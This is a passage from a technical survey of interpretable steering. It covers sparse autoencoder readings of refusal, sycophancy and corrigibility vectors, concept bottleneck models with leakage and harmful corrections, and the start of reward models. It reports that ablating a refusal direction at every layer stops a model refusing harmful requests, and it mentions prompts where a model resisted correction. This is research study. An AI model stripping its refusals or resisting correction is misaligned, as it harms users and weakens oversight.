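Work on refusal gives a rough idea of how much of a vector can be removed without losing most of its effect. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) reports that as researchers removed more of the individual numbers in a refusal vector, its effect weakened slowly at first, then dropped sharply once less than about half of the squared length remained. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) reports that refusal vectors kept most of their effect with about 85% of their numbers set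 to zero in Gemma 2 2B, and about 96% in Llama 3.2 3B. If features behaved the same way, keeping 80% of the squared length would usually be enough.

These shortened vectors are no more readable than the full ones, though, because nobody has a label for the 1,207th number in an activation.

### Why an SAE misreads a steering vector

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) explain in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* why looking for a steering vector's features by feeding it to an SAE's encoder, as if it were an ordinary activation, gives misleading results. They built a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, from 290 pairs of prompts. They then ran this vector and a vector of all zeros through the same public SAE for Gemma 2 2B.

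The sparse autoencoder (SAE) produced nearly identical lists of features for the corrigibility vector and a vector of zeros. Feature 4888 came first on both lists, with an activation of 95 for the corrigibility vector and 89 for the zero vector, followed by feature 15603 at about 36 on both. The features listed for the corrigibility vector therefore came mostly from the SAE's own parameters.

This happens because activations have some content that hardly varies with the text. Along feature 4888 they are strongly negative on average, and the encoder compensates by adding a fixed offset of 86. For an ordinary activation the two roughly cancel, and the feature stays off. But a steering vector is the difference between two averages, so the subtraction removes the constant content. The encoder still adds 86, and the feature appears strongly active. Making the vector longer doesn't help, because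 it doesn't restore the constant content.

The other problem is that SAEs can only add features, never subtract them. A vector for corrigibility should presumably raise some features and lower others. For each of seven behaviours, Mayne and colleagues took the 100 features that differed most between prompts with and without the behaviour, and found that between 44 and 58 of them were more active without it. The SAE can only give these features a value of zero, as if they were irrelevant.

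The encoder may also bring in a feature unrelated to the behaviour. Feature 14004 was active on prompts in which the model resisted correction, so the vector pushes against it. Feature 3517 points in nearly the opposite direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.82, so the encoder treats a push against feature 14004 as a push towards feature 3517, even though feature 3517 was rarely active on either kind of prompt. An auditor who read the resulting list would get a false account of what the vector does.

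These fitting errors don't show that the dictionary lacks the right features. Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the two sets of prompts separately and then subtracting, so that the SAE encodes only ordinary activations and the result can have negative coefficients. Gradient pursuit, a search algorithm, doesn't use the encoder. It picks the feature that best matches the vector, adjusts the coefficients, picks the feature that best matches the remainder, and continues until it reaches a chosen number of features.

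### Refusal, sycophancy and pictures

The forum post *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* reports using gradient pursuit to rewrite a refusal direction in Phi-3 Mini. Removing the original direction from the model's activations at every layer makes the model stop refusing harmful requests, so the researchers could judge a rewritten one by whether removing it had the same effect.

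Two features were enough to outperform the original direction. Judging by the texts that activate them most, both are related to refusal, though one seems to respond more to apologies. Four features performed nearly as well as a dense vector that the researchers had trained specifically for refusal, and accuracy on MMLU didn't drop. When the researchers encoded harmful and harmless texts separately and subtracted the averages, much as Mayne and colleagues recommend, the same two features ranked highest.

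The dense vector was probably easy to beat, so the readable vector's better result does not prove that steering can be made readable without losing effectiveness. The researchers recovered the dense vector from the weights of a modified Phi-3 that someone else had released, and they acknowledge that it may not be the best refusal vector to rewrite. The trained vector is the fairer standard, and the features only approached its performance. The researchers also warn that the results got worse with more or fewer features and come from a single safety classifier and 100 samples. The layer and the SAE were the best of several they had trained, which gave the readable version a further advantage.

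The method worked less well for sycophancy. The researchers derived a vector from multiple-choice questions with flattering and unflattering answers, then rewrote it using three features. When the model steered with the rewritten vector was asked whether everyone should eat candy for every meal, it agreed, but added that it was "not a good idea for several reasons". The original vector produced more wholehearted agreement, but at high strength it reduced the output to noise, which the rewritten vector did not. On Gemma and Gemma 2, no small set of features reproduced the effect.

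The labels suggest a reason, since none of the three features is about flattery. One responded to answers, some of them incorrect, another to repeated phrases, and the third to multiple-choice questions just after the answer. Either the dictionary had no feature for flattery, which would be a vocabulary gap, or the vector itself consisted largely of patterns from the multiple-choice format. Rewriting a vector can therefore reveal something useful about it even when the rewritten version steers badly.

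A dictionary's contents depend heavily on the text used to train it. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a forum post from November 2024, describes SAEs for a small chat version of Qwen 1.5. Those trained on web text yielded no short, readable version of the refusal direction, and their most refusal-related feature steered worse than the direction itself. SAEs trained on chat data reconstructed the direction better and had better refusal features for steering. Web pages presumably contain few polite refusals, so a feature for them would do little to lower an SAE's training loss. This gap in the dictionary came from the choice of training data, so the researchers could narrow it without changing the model.

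Pictures are a more favourable case. *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) steered LLaVA-NeXT, a model that answers questions about images, with dense vectors computed as differences between categories of picture. When steered from hay bales towards pizza, the model described a picnic, so it had kept the outdoor setting. Sums of only 20 SAE features had most of the effect of the dense vectors. Sums of individual neurons worked less well, so the result depended on the SAE features themselves and not only on the small number of parts. But objects such as pizza are easy to name, and the SAEs were trained on more than a million captioned images, so this may be close to the best case for readable steering. Twenty labels are also a lot for a person to combine in their head.

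### A dictionary made from the differences

A general SAE has to cover everything the model might represent. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) instead trained a very small SAE, with 16 features, on the activation differences used to build a single steering vector. For a medical vector, for example, they matched each activation from answers to biomedical questions with the most similar one from general answers and took the difference. The SAE learned to reconstruct each of these thousands of differences from about four features. Because it was trained on differences, they aren't unusual inputs for it, and a direction that a general SAE would have to subtract can have its own feature.

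The labels also have a different source, a language model that compared replies with and without steering and described what had changed. Each label is therefore a claim about the feature's effect. Other judges discarded features whose labels were irrelevant, didn't match the effect on new instructions, or duplicated another label. Two to seven features remained in each setting. In one layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, the medical vector split into features for cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings, and disease.

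Hiramatsu and colleagues then checked whether each feature had the same effect on different instructions. They steered replies to 128 instructions, had a language model name the concept that steering had introduced in each, and measured how similar those names were. In seven of eight settings, the features were on average more consistent than the dense vector. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, the medical vector scored 0.18 and its features averaged 0.46. The exception was a vector meant to capture unsafe content in general. It turned out to be almost entirely about cyberattacks, so it was already very consistent.

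Some of the improvement comes from discarding the poor features. When Hiramatsu and colleagues filtered randomly chosen differences in the same way, those also became more consistent than the dense vector, though in most settings less consistent than the SAE's features. Consistency is also only one component of effectiveness. A feature that always brings up disease is predictable, but a developer who wants a generally medical style may still prefer the dense vector. The researchers didn't test whether the remaining features, added together, steer as well as the original vector.

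### What the dictionary leaves out

SAE reconstruction error was up to 35% of the activation variance in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, and about 22% in a Gemma 2 2B SAE from the refusal and sycophancy study. Developers usually add this error back when they steer, but they still can't use the labelled features to control any behaviour that depends on it.

Rajaram and colleagues measured how much their models depended on the part of the activations that the SAEs fail to reproduce. Replacing only the image activations with the SAE's approximations slightly lowered accuracy on questions about pictures. Replacing the text activations too lowered accuracy almost to chance, and the model stopped giving coherent answers. They think the SAEs had seen too few texts like the test questions, because the SAEs were trained mainly on captions with simple instructions.

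In principle, a larger dictionary should help because it can contain every feature of a smaller one. For a given number of active features, the lowest achievable error therefore can't rise as the dictionary grows, though it may not fall to zero. The 35% figure is an upper limit for dictionaries of 1, 4 and 34 million features, so we can't tell from it how much the extra features helped. Allowing more features to be active on each token also reduces the error, but makes the description longer and harder to follow.

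Part of the error may have a cause that a larger dictionary doesn't directly address. An SAE describes an activation as a sum of directions, but Rajaram and colleagues mention evidence that models store some simple information, such as the days of the week, in a nonlinear form. Several features together might approximate such a structure, but no single feature would correspond to the whole idea.

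### Learning to steer with features

SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction, and *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) points out that features trained this way need not be useful for steering. One response is to keep the dictionary and use training to set how far each feature is turned up or down. Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues (2026) did this on Gemma 2 2B in *YaPO*. Their experiment is unusually informative because it varies the steering vector's form and its source separately. The vector is either a list of changes to SAE features or an ordinary dense vector, and it is obtained either by averaging examples or by training on pairs of better and worse answers.

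The task was to answer everyday questions in a way that fits a particular country, such as Brazil or Portugal. Some prompts named the country, while others left the model to infer it from dialect and context. The table shows average results across a mix of both. A language model scored the open-ended answers out of 10.

| Task | No steering | Dense, averaged | Features, averaged | Dense, trained | Features, trained |
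|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, multiple choice | 24.1% | 41.0% | 39.4% | 28.9% | 41.7% |
| Arabic, multiple choice | 19.3% | 20.0% | 22.7% | 22.5% | 25.0% |
| Portuguese, open-ended | 5.49 | 2.60 | 5.45 | 5.87 | 5.62 |
| Arabic, open-ended | 3.00 | 2.10 | 2.93 | 3.10 | 3.27 |

The feature version beat its dense counterpart in six of the eight comparisons. In two of those six, averaged features made open-ended answers slightly worse than no steering, and won only because the dense vector made them much worse. Among the trained vectors, features won every comparison except the one on open-ended answers in Portuguese. No method changed MMLU accuracy by more than about a percentage point.

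So steering through an SAE's features needn't weaken a control, but the trained vector isn't readable. Its training doesn't penalize changing many features, so it may change thousands of them slightly. It also has more freedom than a dense vector because it has one adjustable number per feature, and an SAE has far more features than an activation has numbers.

The feature version can even change a text's features by different amounts depending on the text, which a fixed dense vector can't do. The method doesn't let any feature fall below zero, so if training has set a feature to go down by 5, a value of 8 drops to 3, a value of 3 drops to 0, and a value of 0 doesn't change. This variation may explain some of the advantage. Training speed may explain more. In the examples that Bounhar and colleagues show, the loss for the feature version fell below 0.1 within 150 steps, while the loss for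 the dense version was still above 0.3 after 600. With longer training or different settings, the dense vector might have caught up.

Measuring how much effectiveness is lost to readability would also require limiting training to a fixed number of features, say five, whose labels someone had checked against their effects. Repeating the training with 10, 50 and 500 features would then show how quickly the score recovers as the list becomes too long to read.

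## Concept bottleneck models: missing concepts, leakage and human corrections

Developers of a concept bottleneck model (CBM) choose its named concepts before training, so they don't have to guess at labels afterwards, as they do when steering with SAE features. But their list may leave out something the task needs. CBMs are useful for studying such vocabulary gaps because researchers can delete concepts from the list and measure how far accuracy falls.

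### From input to concepts to answer

A CBM consists of two networks in a row. The concept encoder $g$ takes an input $x$, such as a photo of a bird, and predicts a list of concepts, such as whether the wings are black. The label predictor $f$ sees only that list and predicts the answer, such as the species:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}).$$

The label predictor is often a single linear layer, so a person can look up how much each concept counts towards each species.

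Each training example needs an input, the true concepts $c$ and the true label $y$. Koh and colleagues introduced three ways of training CBMs in 2020:

| Training | The concept encoder learns to | The label predictor learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | predict the true concepts | the true concepts |
| Sequential | predict the true concepts | the finished encoder's predictions |
| Joint | predict the true concepts and help the label predictor | the encoder's predictions, while both networks are still changing |

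Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, write the goal of joint training as

$$\min_{g,f}\; \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_c\big(g(x), c\big) + \mathcal{L}_y\big(f(g(x)), y\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_c$ penalizes wrong concepts, $\mathcal{L}_y$ penalizes wrong labels, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter. If $\lambda$ is zero, the result is an ordinary network whose "concepts" have no fixed meaning.

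CBMs also differ in what the encoder passes on for each concept, which is only a yes or no in a hard CBM and a probability, such as 0.85, in a soft CBM.

In a concept correction, a person replaces a predicted concept with its true value and the label predictor runs again. Someone who can't tell a gull from a tern may still see that the model has the wing colour wrong. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) points out that people can also use corrections to give hints. A radiologist could tell the model that an X-ray shows bone spurs before the model has processed the image.

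### Accuracy with a full list of concepts

Much of the research uses CUB, a set of 11,788 photos of 200 bird species. Its standard version has 112 yes-or-no concepts, and all photos of a species share the same values, so the correct list always identifies the species. AwA2 has photos of 50 kinds of animal with 85 concepts. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, trained several kinds of CBM on both, and on a third dataset called aPY:

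| Accuracy | CUB | AwA2 | aPY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 91.9% | 89.3% | 86.6% |
| Hard CBM, independent training | 64.4% | 83.6% | – |
| Soft CBM, joint training | 70.8% | 87.6% | 79.7% |
| CBM that predicts concepts one after another | 76.1% | 88.4% | 87.3% |

The best CBM in this table scores about 16 points lower than the ordinary network on CUB, 1 point lower on AwA2, and slightly higher on aPY.

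The large gap on CUB doesn't appear in every study. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reports 69.6% for a hard CBM with all 112 concepts and 68.6% for an ordinary network. The CBMs in the two studies perform fairly similarly, but the ordinary networks differ by 23 points. The accuracy lost to legibility is measured against the best unrestricted method, so the stronger network is the better standard. Galliamov and colleagues describe their network as a CBM trained only to predict labels, which would make the comparison fair.

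The accuracy loss on CUB comes from wrongly predicted concepts rather than missing ones, because the 112 concepts are enough to identify every species. Galliamov and colleagues' CBMs get about 95.6% of concepts right, which leaves an average of five wrong per photo. Some of these errors may be unavoidable. The concept values describe the species rather than the individual photo, so the encoder has to predict the colour of a bird's tail even when the tail is out of sight.

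### When the list leaves something out

A set of concepts is complete if, once someone knows them, the input reveals nothing more about the label. Espinosa Zarlenga expresses this with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0.$$

Here $Y$ is the label, $X$ the input and $C$ the true concepts. One bit is the amount of information needed to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

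Suppose there are four equally likely species, and two traits, a hooked beak and red wings, tell them apart. A photo shows both traits, so it provides the two bits needed to identify the species. But the annotators recorded only the beak, which provides one bit, so the information in the photo that the concepts lack, $I(Y;X\mid C)$, is one bit. Even a perfect beak detector leaves two equally likely species, which caps accuracy at 50%. More photos or a larger network wouldn't help as long as the label predictor receives only whether the beak is hooked. Annotating the wings as well would reduce the missing information to zero and raise the cap to 100%.

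Marcou and colleagues removed most of the concepts from CUB and AwA2 and trained the models again. Two of their models can use information outside the named concepts: one represents each concept with a list of numbers (an embedding), and the other adds a side channel of unnamed numbers. They also trained a linear layer that received the true concepts instead of predictions:

| Accuracy | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
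|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Hard CBM | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Concept embeddings | 70.5% | 64.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| CBM with side channel | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |
| Linear layer, true concepts | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |

The hard CBM lost 22 points on CUB and 24 on AwA2. The ordinary network's score on CUB also differs by 4 points between the two versions, although its predictions don't go through the concepts, so differences of that size may come from the set-up.

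The last row helps separate two causes of the accuracy gap. With nine concepts on AwA2, the hard CBM is 24 points behind the ordinary network. Giving the linear layer the true concepts recovers 8 of those points, so those 8 come from errors in predicting concepts. The other 16 come from missing concepts, at least when the label predictor is linear. A more flexible predictor might get more out of the same nine concepts.

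On CUB, the true values of just 22 concepts give 84.9% accuracy, far better than the ordinary network's 64.8%. Though incomplete, the 22 concepts would be enough to beat this network if the encoder could predict them well. Shortening the list seems to have hurt the hard CBM partly by making each error more serious. With 112 overlapping concepts, the label predictor can use the others to compensate for a wrong wing colour, but with 22 it has fewer concepts to draw on.

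### How leakage restores accuracy

The embeddings and the side channel kept most of their accuracy because they carry information that the named concepts don't contain. This is called leakage, and it can happen even when every visible part of the model has a name.

Take the four species again, with only the beak annotated. A soft CBM could learn these scores for "hooked beak":

| Hooked beak | Red wings | Score for "hooked beak" |
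|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.97 |
| Yes | No | 0.85 |
| No | Yes | 0.15 |
| No | No | 0.03 |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so concept accuracy is 100%. The label predictor can also tell all four species apart by the exact score, so its accuracy is 100% instead of 50%. But a person would read 0.85 as slight doubt about the beak, when it means that the wings aren't red. If that person correctly confirmed the beak by setting the score to 1, which is close to 0.97, the label predictor would switch from the right species to the red-winged one.

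Joint training encourages this arrangement. With the usual logarithmic losses, using 0.85 and 0.15 for half the birds adds about 0.07 to the average concept loss and removes up to 0.69 from the label loss. Raising $\lambda$ increases the penalty for the leak, but training could reduce that penalty by moving the scores closer together, say to 0.97 and 0.95. Parisini and colleagues found that leakage fell as they raised $\lambda$ but levelled off above zero. When $\lambda$ was very high, the models often learned the task badly.

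A model can have leakage that doesn't show up at all in its accuracy figures. Parisini and colleagues compared two soft CBMs on computer-generated images of simple shapes, one trained with $\lambda = 0.1$ and the other with $\lambda = 0.01$. Both predicted the concepts and the labels almost perfectly. They then replaced every predicted concept with its true value. The first model was as accurate as a label predictor trained on the true concepts, while the second was 67 percentage points below that predictor. The second model had already predicted the concepts almost perfectly, so the accuracy it lost must have depended on the exact scores, as in the beak example.

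To measure leakage directly, they compare how much a predicted concept reveals about the label with how much the true concept reveals:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

$H(y)$, the total uncertainty about the label, is two bits in the beak example. The true beak value provides one bit and the leaky score provides two, so the leakage score is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar quantity, $I(y;\hat{c}\mid c)$, which is the information about the label that the predicted concepts add when the true ones are already known. The paper estimates it by training one classifier with the predictions and one without. On synthetic data with a known amount of leakage, the estimates mostly moved in the right direction but were sometimes negative, which is impossible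 for the true value.

Concept embeddings give leakage more room. The model computes two vectors for each concept, $\hat{c}^{+}$ for when it is present and $\hat{c}^{-}$ for when it is absent, and blends them according to the predicted probability $p$:

$$\hat{c}^{w} = p\,\hat{c}^{+} + (1-p)\,\hat{c}^{-}.$$

The label predictor receives only the blend. A correction sets $p$ to 0 or 1, which selects one of the vectors, but that vector is still computed from the image and can encode anything in it. Parisini and colleagues cite earlier results in which these models kept nearly all their accuracy on CUB after researchers removed up to 90% of the annotated concepts. The accuracy is impressive, but the result is worrying if the concepts are meant to explain the model's answers, because those answers apparently depend very little on which concepts have names.

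A side channel is the most visible form of leakage. The label predictor receives a list $z$ of unnamed numbers along with the named concepts, so that $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c}, z)$. A reader can see that the channel exists, whereas in a soft CBM the beak score can also carry information about the wings without any visible sign.

Missing concepts are the most obvious cause of leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained models with complete and incomplete lists of concepts and found more leakage with the incomplete lists in 14 of 15 comparisons. Leakage can also occur when the label predictor is too simple. When the label depended on the concepts in a nonlinear way and the label predictor was linear, leakage rose in 7 of 9 comparisons, because the model learned to encode in the concept scores the combinations of concepts that the predictor couldn't represent. Using a simple label predictor to make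 the final step easy to follow may therefore make the concept scores misleading.

### Whether to remove leakage or accept some of it

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues for removing leakage. It contends that ordinary training requires each concept's representation to contain the concept but does nothing to keep other information out. The paper's minimal CBM adds a component that predicts the representation from the true concept alone. Training penalizes the difference between the predicted and actual representations, with a weight $\gamma$. In the beak example, this component would receive only the fact that the beak is hooked, so it couldn't predict whether the score was 0.97 or 0.85, and the penalty would push the two scores together.

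The effect on accuracy depended on how much the task needed the missing information. On CUB, with fewer than half of the concept groups annotated, an ordinary CBM scored 77.6%. A minimal CBM scored 78.3% with a mild penalty and 73.5% with a strong one. On the MPI3D image dataset, the models had to name an object's shape using concepts that described other properties of the scene. The ordinary CBM scored 99.9%, while the minimal CBM scored 92.7% with the mild penalty and 24.9% with the strong one. Almudévar and colleagues don't regard this drop as a failure, because concepts that barely describe the shape shouldn't allow a model to name it, and the ordinary CBM's score was therefore misleading about what its concepts could do.

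Even the strong penalty left most of the leakage on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of animals and vehicles. Almudévar and colleagues measured how much the representation reduced uncertainty about attributes outside the list, beyond what the concepts themselves explained. This reduction fell from 28.1% to zero on MPI3D, but only from 18.5% to 17.6% on CIFAR-10.

Parisini and colleagues also oppose leakage, mainly because of its effect on high-risk decisions. In their example, a model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the grade score. A doctor who corrected the grade would then also change what the model infers about spread. Parisini and colleagues advise developers to train several label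 predictors on the true concepts before building anything else. They consider the task unsuitable for a concept-based model with those data if none of the predictors is accurate enough and nobody can annotate more concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks that strict bottlenecks are impractical for most real tasks, since real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. The alternative is benign leakage, which has to meet two conditions. Let $R$ be the part of the representation that corrections leave alone. Sufficiency means that $R$ contains everything about the label that the concepts miss:

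$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C).$$

Localization means that each concept's contribution is only in the part that a correction changes. In the bird example, the beak score would describe only the beak, and the wing colour would be in $R$. Ideally, confirming the beak then wouldn't change the model's information about the wings.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training loss that penalizes wrong labels when all concepts have their true values:

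$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathcal{L}_y\big(f(c, z),\, y\big).$$

The model then has to learn to use true concepts together with whatever is in the side channel. On CUB with 22 concepts, a model with a side channel of 500 unnamed numbers and this extra loss scored 73.3%, while an independently trained CBM without a side channel scored 47.6%. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, and the leaky model's accuracy rose with further corrections.

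Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights each label predictor used for each species. The leaky model and the strict one shared 4.3 of the five on average, nearly as many as two strict models trained from different random starting points (4.5). Without the extra loss, the leaky model shared only 2.0. This suggests the leaky model uses the named concepts much as the strict one does. But the comparison covers only the largest weights, and the 500 unnamed numbers could together dominate the answer even if each had a small weight. The 26-point advantage suggests their combined effect is considerable.

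Good results after corrections are also weaker evidence than they seem. Parisini and colleagues found that concept embeddings trained with corrections can develop what they call alignment leakage. On CUB and one synthetic dataset, the vector that a true correction would select contained more information about the label than the vector for the opposite value. Accuracy may therefore rise after a correction partly because the person has selected a more informative vector, not only because the model now has the right concept.

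Removing leakage doesn't always reduce accuracy. Galliamov and colleagues penalize the information that the concepts carry about the input, while still training them to predict the label. On CUB, the better of their two versions raised the accuracy of the hard, independently trained CBM from 64.4% to 69.1% and that of the soft, jointly trained one from 70.8% to 72.7%. On aPY, the soft CBM rose from 79.7% to 86.0%, almost level with the ordinary network. The results on AwA2 were mixed. A restriction can improve accuracy when it stops a model from fitting chance patterns in limited training data.

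Galliamov and colleagues also report much less leakage, but one of their measures is questionable. For this measure, they train a network to predict each concept from another concept's representation. Their soft CBM's score fell from 4.69 to 2.00, below the 3.77 of the unmodified hard CBM with independent training. According to Parisini and colleagues, the design of a hard CBM trained this way prevents leakage, so its score should have been near zero if the measure were reliable.

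### How a true correction can produce a wrong answer

A side channel can also make corrections harmful. Suppose the label is "yes" if a bird has exactly one of two traits, $c$ and $u$. Logicians call this "exclusive or", or XOR, and write it $y = c \oplus u$. Only $c$ has a name. The encoder predicts it as $\hat{c}$ and stores $z = y \oplus \hat{c}$ in the side channel. The label predictor combines the two:

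$$\hat{y} = \hat{c} \oplus z = \hat{c} \oplus (y \oplus \hat{c}) = y.$$

Applying $\hat{c}$ twice cancels it out, so the label is correct even when the concept is wrong. A model that makes 10 concept errors on 100 photos still labels all 100 correctly.

A person then corrects the 10 wrong concepts. In one of these photos, $c$ is 1 and $u$ is 0, so the correct label is 1. The encoder had predicted 0 for the concept and stored 1 in the side channel, so the label predictor computed 0 ⊕ 1 and got the right answer. After the correction, it computes 1 ⊕ 1, which is 0. The labels of the other nine photos also become wrong, so the model now has 100 correct concepts and 10 wrong labels. This happens because the side channel still compensates for the mistakes that the person corrected.

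*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar construction to test the two conditions for benign leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga, a co-author, had already conceded that good representations aren't enough if the label predictor misuses them, and the paper proves how bad the result of that misuse can be.

Its label is a number, $Y = C + bU$, where $C$ and $U$ are independent and each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Only $C$ has a name, and the encoder gets it wrong with probability $p$. The side channel stores $Z = \hat{C} \oplus U$, and the label predictor recovers $U$ by combining that value with the concept:

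$$f(\hat{C}, Z) = \hat{C} + b\,(\hat{C} \oplus Z).$$

Before a correction, the recovered $U$ is always right, so a concept error makes the answer wrong by 1. After a correction, the label predictor combines $Z$ with a different concept value from the one used to produce $Z$, so it recovers the wrong $U$ and the answer is wrong by $b$. The average squared error rises from $p$ to $b^2 p$.

With $b = 100$, for example, a bird with both traits has a label of 101. If the encoder misses the named trait, the side channel stores 0 ⊕ 1 = 1 and the prediction is 0 + 100 = 100, which is off by 1. Correcting the concept changes the prediction to 1 + 100 × (1 ⊕ 1) = 1, which is off by 100. If the encoder is wrong once in 100 cases, correcting its errors raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 100.

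Localization holds exactly in this construction. Sufficiency fails only by the uncertainty in the encoder's errors. When $p$ is 1%, this is 0.08 bits out of the 1 bit that the side channel should contain. Decreasing $p$ brings the model arbitrarily close to sufficiency, and increasing $b$ then raises the harm without limit. The two conditions therefore do not bound the harm, even when they very nearly hold.

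The added error, $(b^2-1)p$, grows without bound as $b$ increases, but this partly reflects the units, because a larger $b$ also spreads the labels further apart. The labels' variance is $(1+b^2)/4$, so the added error is always less than $4p$ times the variance. If the encoder is wrong 1% of the time, correcting its errors adds less than 4% of the error from always guessing the average label. The number of wrong answers doesn't rise, because the same cases were already slightly wrong before the corrections.

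With hard concepts, correcting a concept can't lower accuracy by more than that concept's error rate, because the correction changes nothing in the cases where the encoder was already right. Soft scores have no such limit. Replacing 0.85 with 1 changes the input to the label predictor even when the concept was right, which is how Parisini and colleagues' model could lose so much accuracy with nearly perfect concepts.

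### Training a model to accept corrections

Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss covers only the case where every concept is correct. In practice, people correct a few concepts and stop. Suppose the label loss is 0.50 without corrections, 0.58 after one and 0.40 after two. A person who stops after one correction has increased the loss, even though a second correction would have brought it below its starting value.

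Verghese and colleagues therefore penalize every step on which one more true concept raises the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S)\big].$$

Here $S$ is the set of concepts already corrected, $i$ is the next one, and $\ell$ is the label loss for a single example. In the case above, the first correction would incur a penalty of 0.08 and the second none. There are too many possible steps to check them all, so training samples five for each batch. The penalty can change the side channel and the label predictor but has no direct effect on the concept predictions. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by making those predictions less accurate.

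The researchers tested this on CUB with 80 different lists of 50 concepts. For each list, they trained three models with a side channel, then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With ordinary training, correcting all 50 concepts made the model slightly worse, raising the average loss by 0.0198. With $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$ added, correcting them all lowered the loss very slightly, but in 91.2% of the orders the model was still worse at some point than with no corrections. Adding $\mathcal{L}_{\text{mono}}$ as well reduced that share to 51.4%, and the average worst rise in loss fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy without corrections stayed at about 78% in all three cases, although the extra losses made the concept predictions slightly less accurate.

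The 51.4% share is less alarming than it sounds because it counts any rise above one hundred-millionth. Even the earlier figure of 0.0054 means that the typical probability of the right species fell by only about half a percent of its value. But these are averages over all test photos, and a person corrects one photo at a time. A correction that helps on average could still make the answer wrong for a particular photo.

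Marcou and colleagues deal with the same problem by updating the side channel whenever someone corrects a concept. Their model learns how the named and unnamed numbers vary together. For one concept score $s$ and one unnamed number $r$, the update is

$$r_{\text{new}} = r + \frac{\mathrm{cov}(r, s)}{\mathrm{var}(s)}\,(s_{\text{new}} - s).$$

If the ratio is 0.5 and a correction raises the concept score by 4, the unnamed number rises by 2. On CUB with 22 concepts, correcting all of them brought accuracy above 90%. The linear layer reached 84.9% when given only the true concepts, so the model had combined the corrections with useful information from the side channel.

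This success also depended on training with $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$. When Marcou and colleagues left it out and enlarged the side channel from 20 to 500 numbers, corrections hardly changed the accuracy. The update works only if the unnamed numbers are correlated with the concepts. In Verghese and colleagues' construction, the stored value is uncorrelated with the predicted concept, so the update would not change it and the correction would still do harm.

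### Which losses training can remove

Better training can reduce errors in predicting concepts, keep unrelated information out of the scores, and make corrections safer, all without new concepts. But no training method can raise the four-species model's accuracy above 50% while its label predictor is given only whether the beak is hooked. The missing bit of information must come from either a new annotated concept or an unnamed channel.

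In Marcou and colleagues' experiments, increasing the number of concepts from 22 to 112 on CUB raised the hard CBM's accuracy from 47.9% to 69.6%. On AwA2, increasing it from 9 to 85 raised accuracy from 68.2% to 92.3%, within a point of the ordinary network. The large losses with short lists therefore came from missing concepts and from errors that short lists make worse, and people could reduce them by adding concepts that already had names. Galliamov and colleagues' results on CUB, with a much stronger network, show that even a complete list may leave a large loss if the model can't predict the concepts reliably.

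Someone has to supply the longer list of concepts, and for many tasks no such list exists. Language models can now propose concepts, and GPT-3 proposed the 143 attributes used with CIFAR-10. But Espinosa Zarlenga notes that models built on automatically generated lists still tend to perform worse than opaque networks, and that the method works only for concepts people can put into words. Bottlenecks inside language models have the same problem on a larger scale, so Madsen and colleagues' model keeps unnamed concepts alongside its 33,000 named ones.

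A side channel can make a concept bottleneck model accurate, and training can make the model respond sensibly to corrections, but neither makes the channel readable. If every part of a readable control must have a stated meaning, Espinosa Zarlenga's 73.3% counts as an unrestricted model's score. The readable model with the same 22 concepts scored 47.6%, so a developer who refused to rely on 500 numbers that nobody can explain would give up about 26 points.

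## Reward models built from readable features

A concept bottleneck model uses its named parts to make one prediction at a time. A reward model has a wider influence because developers use its scores to train another model, which learns to behave in ways that score highly. If the reward is readable, a developer could see before training starts what it is likely to encourage.

### From comparisons to a score

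To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace the part that predicts the next token with a value head, which turns the last activation into a single number. They then train it on people's comparisons of replies. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of reply $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_c$ is the chosen reply and $y_r$ the rejected one, the usual loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

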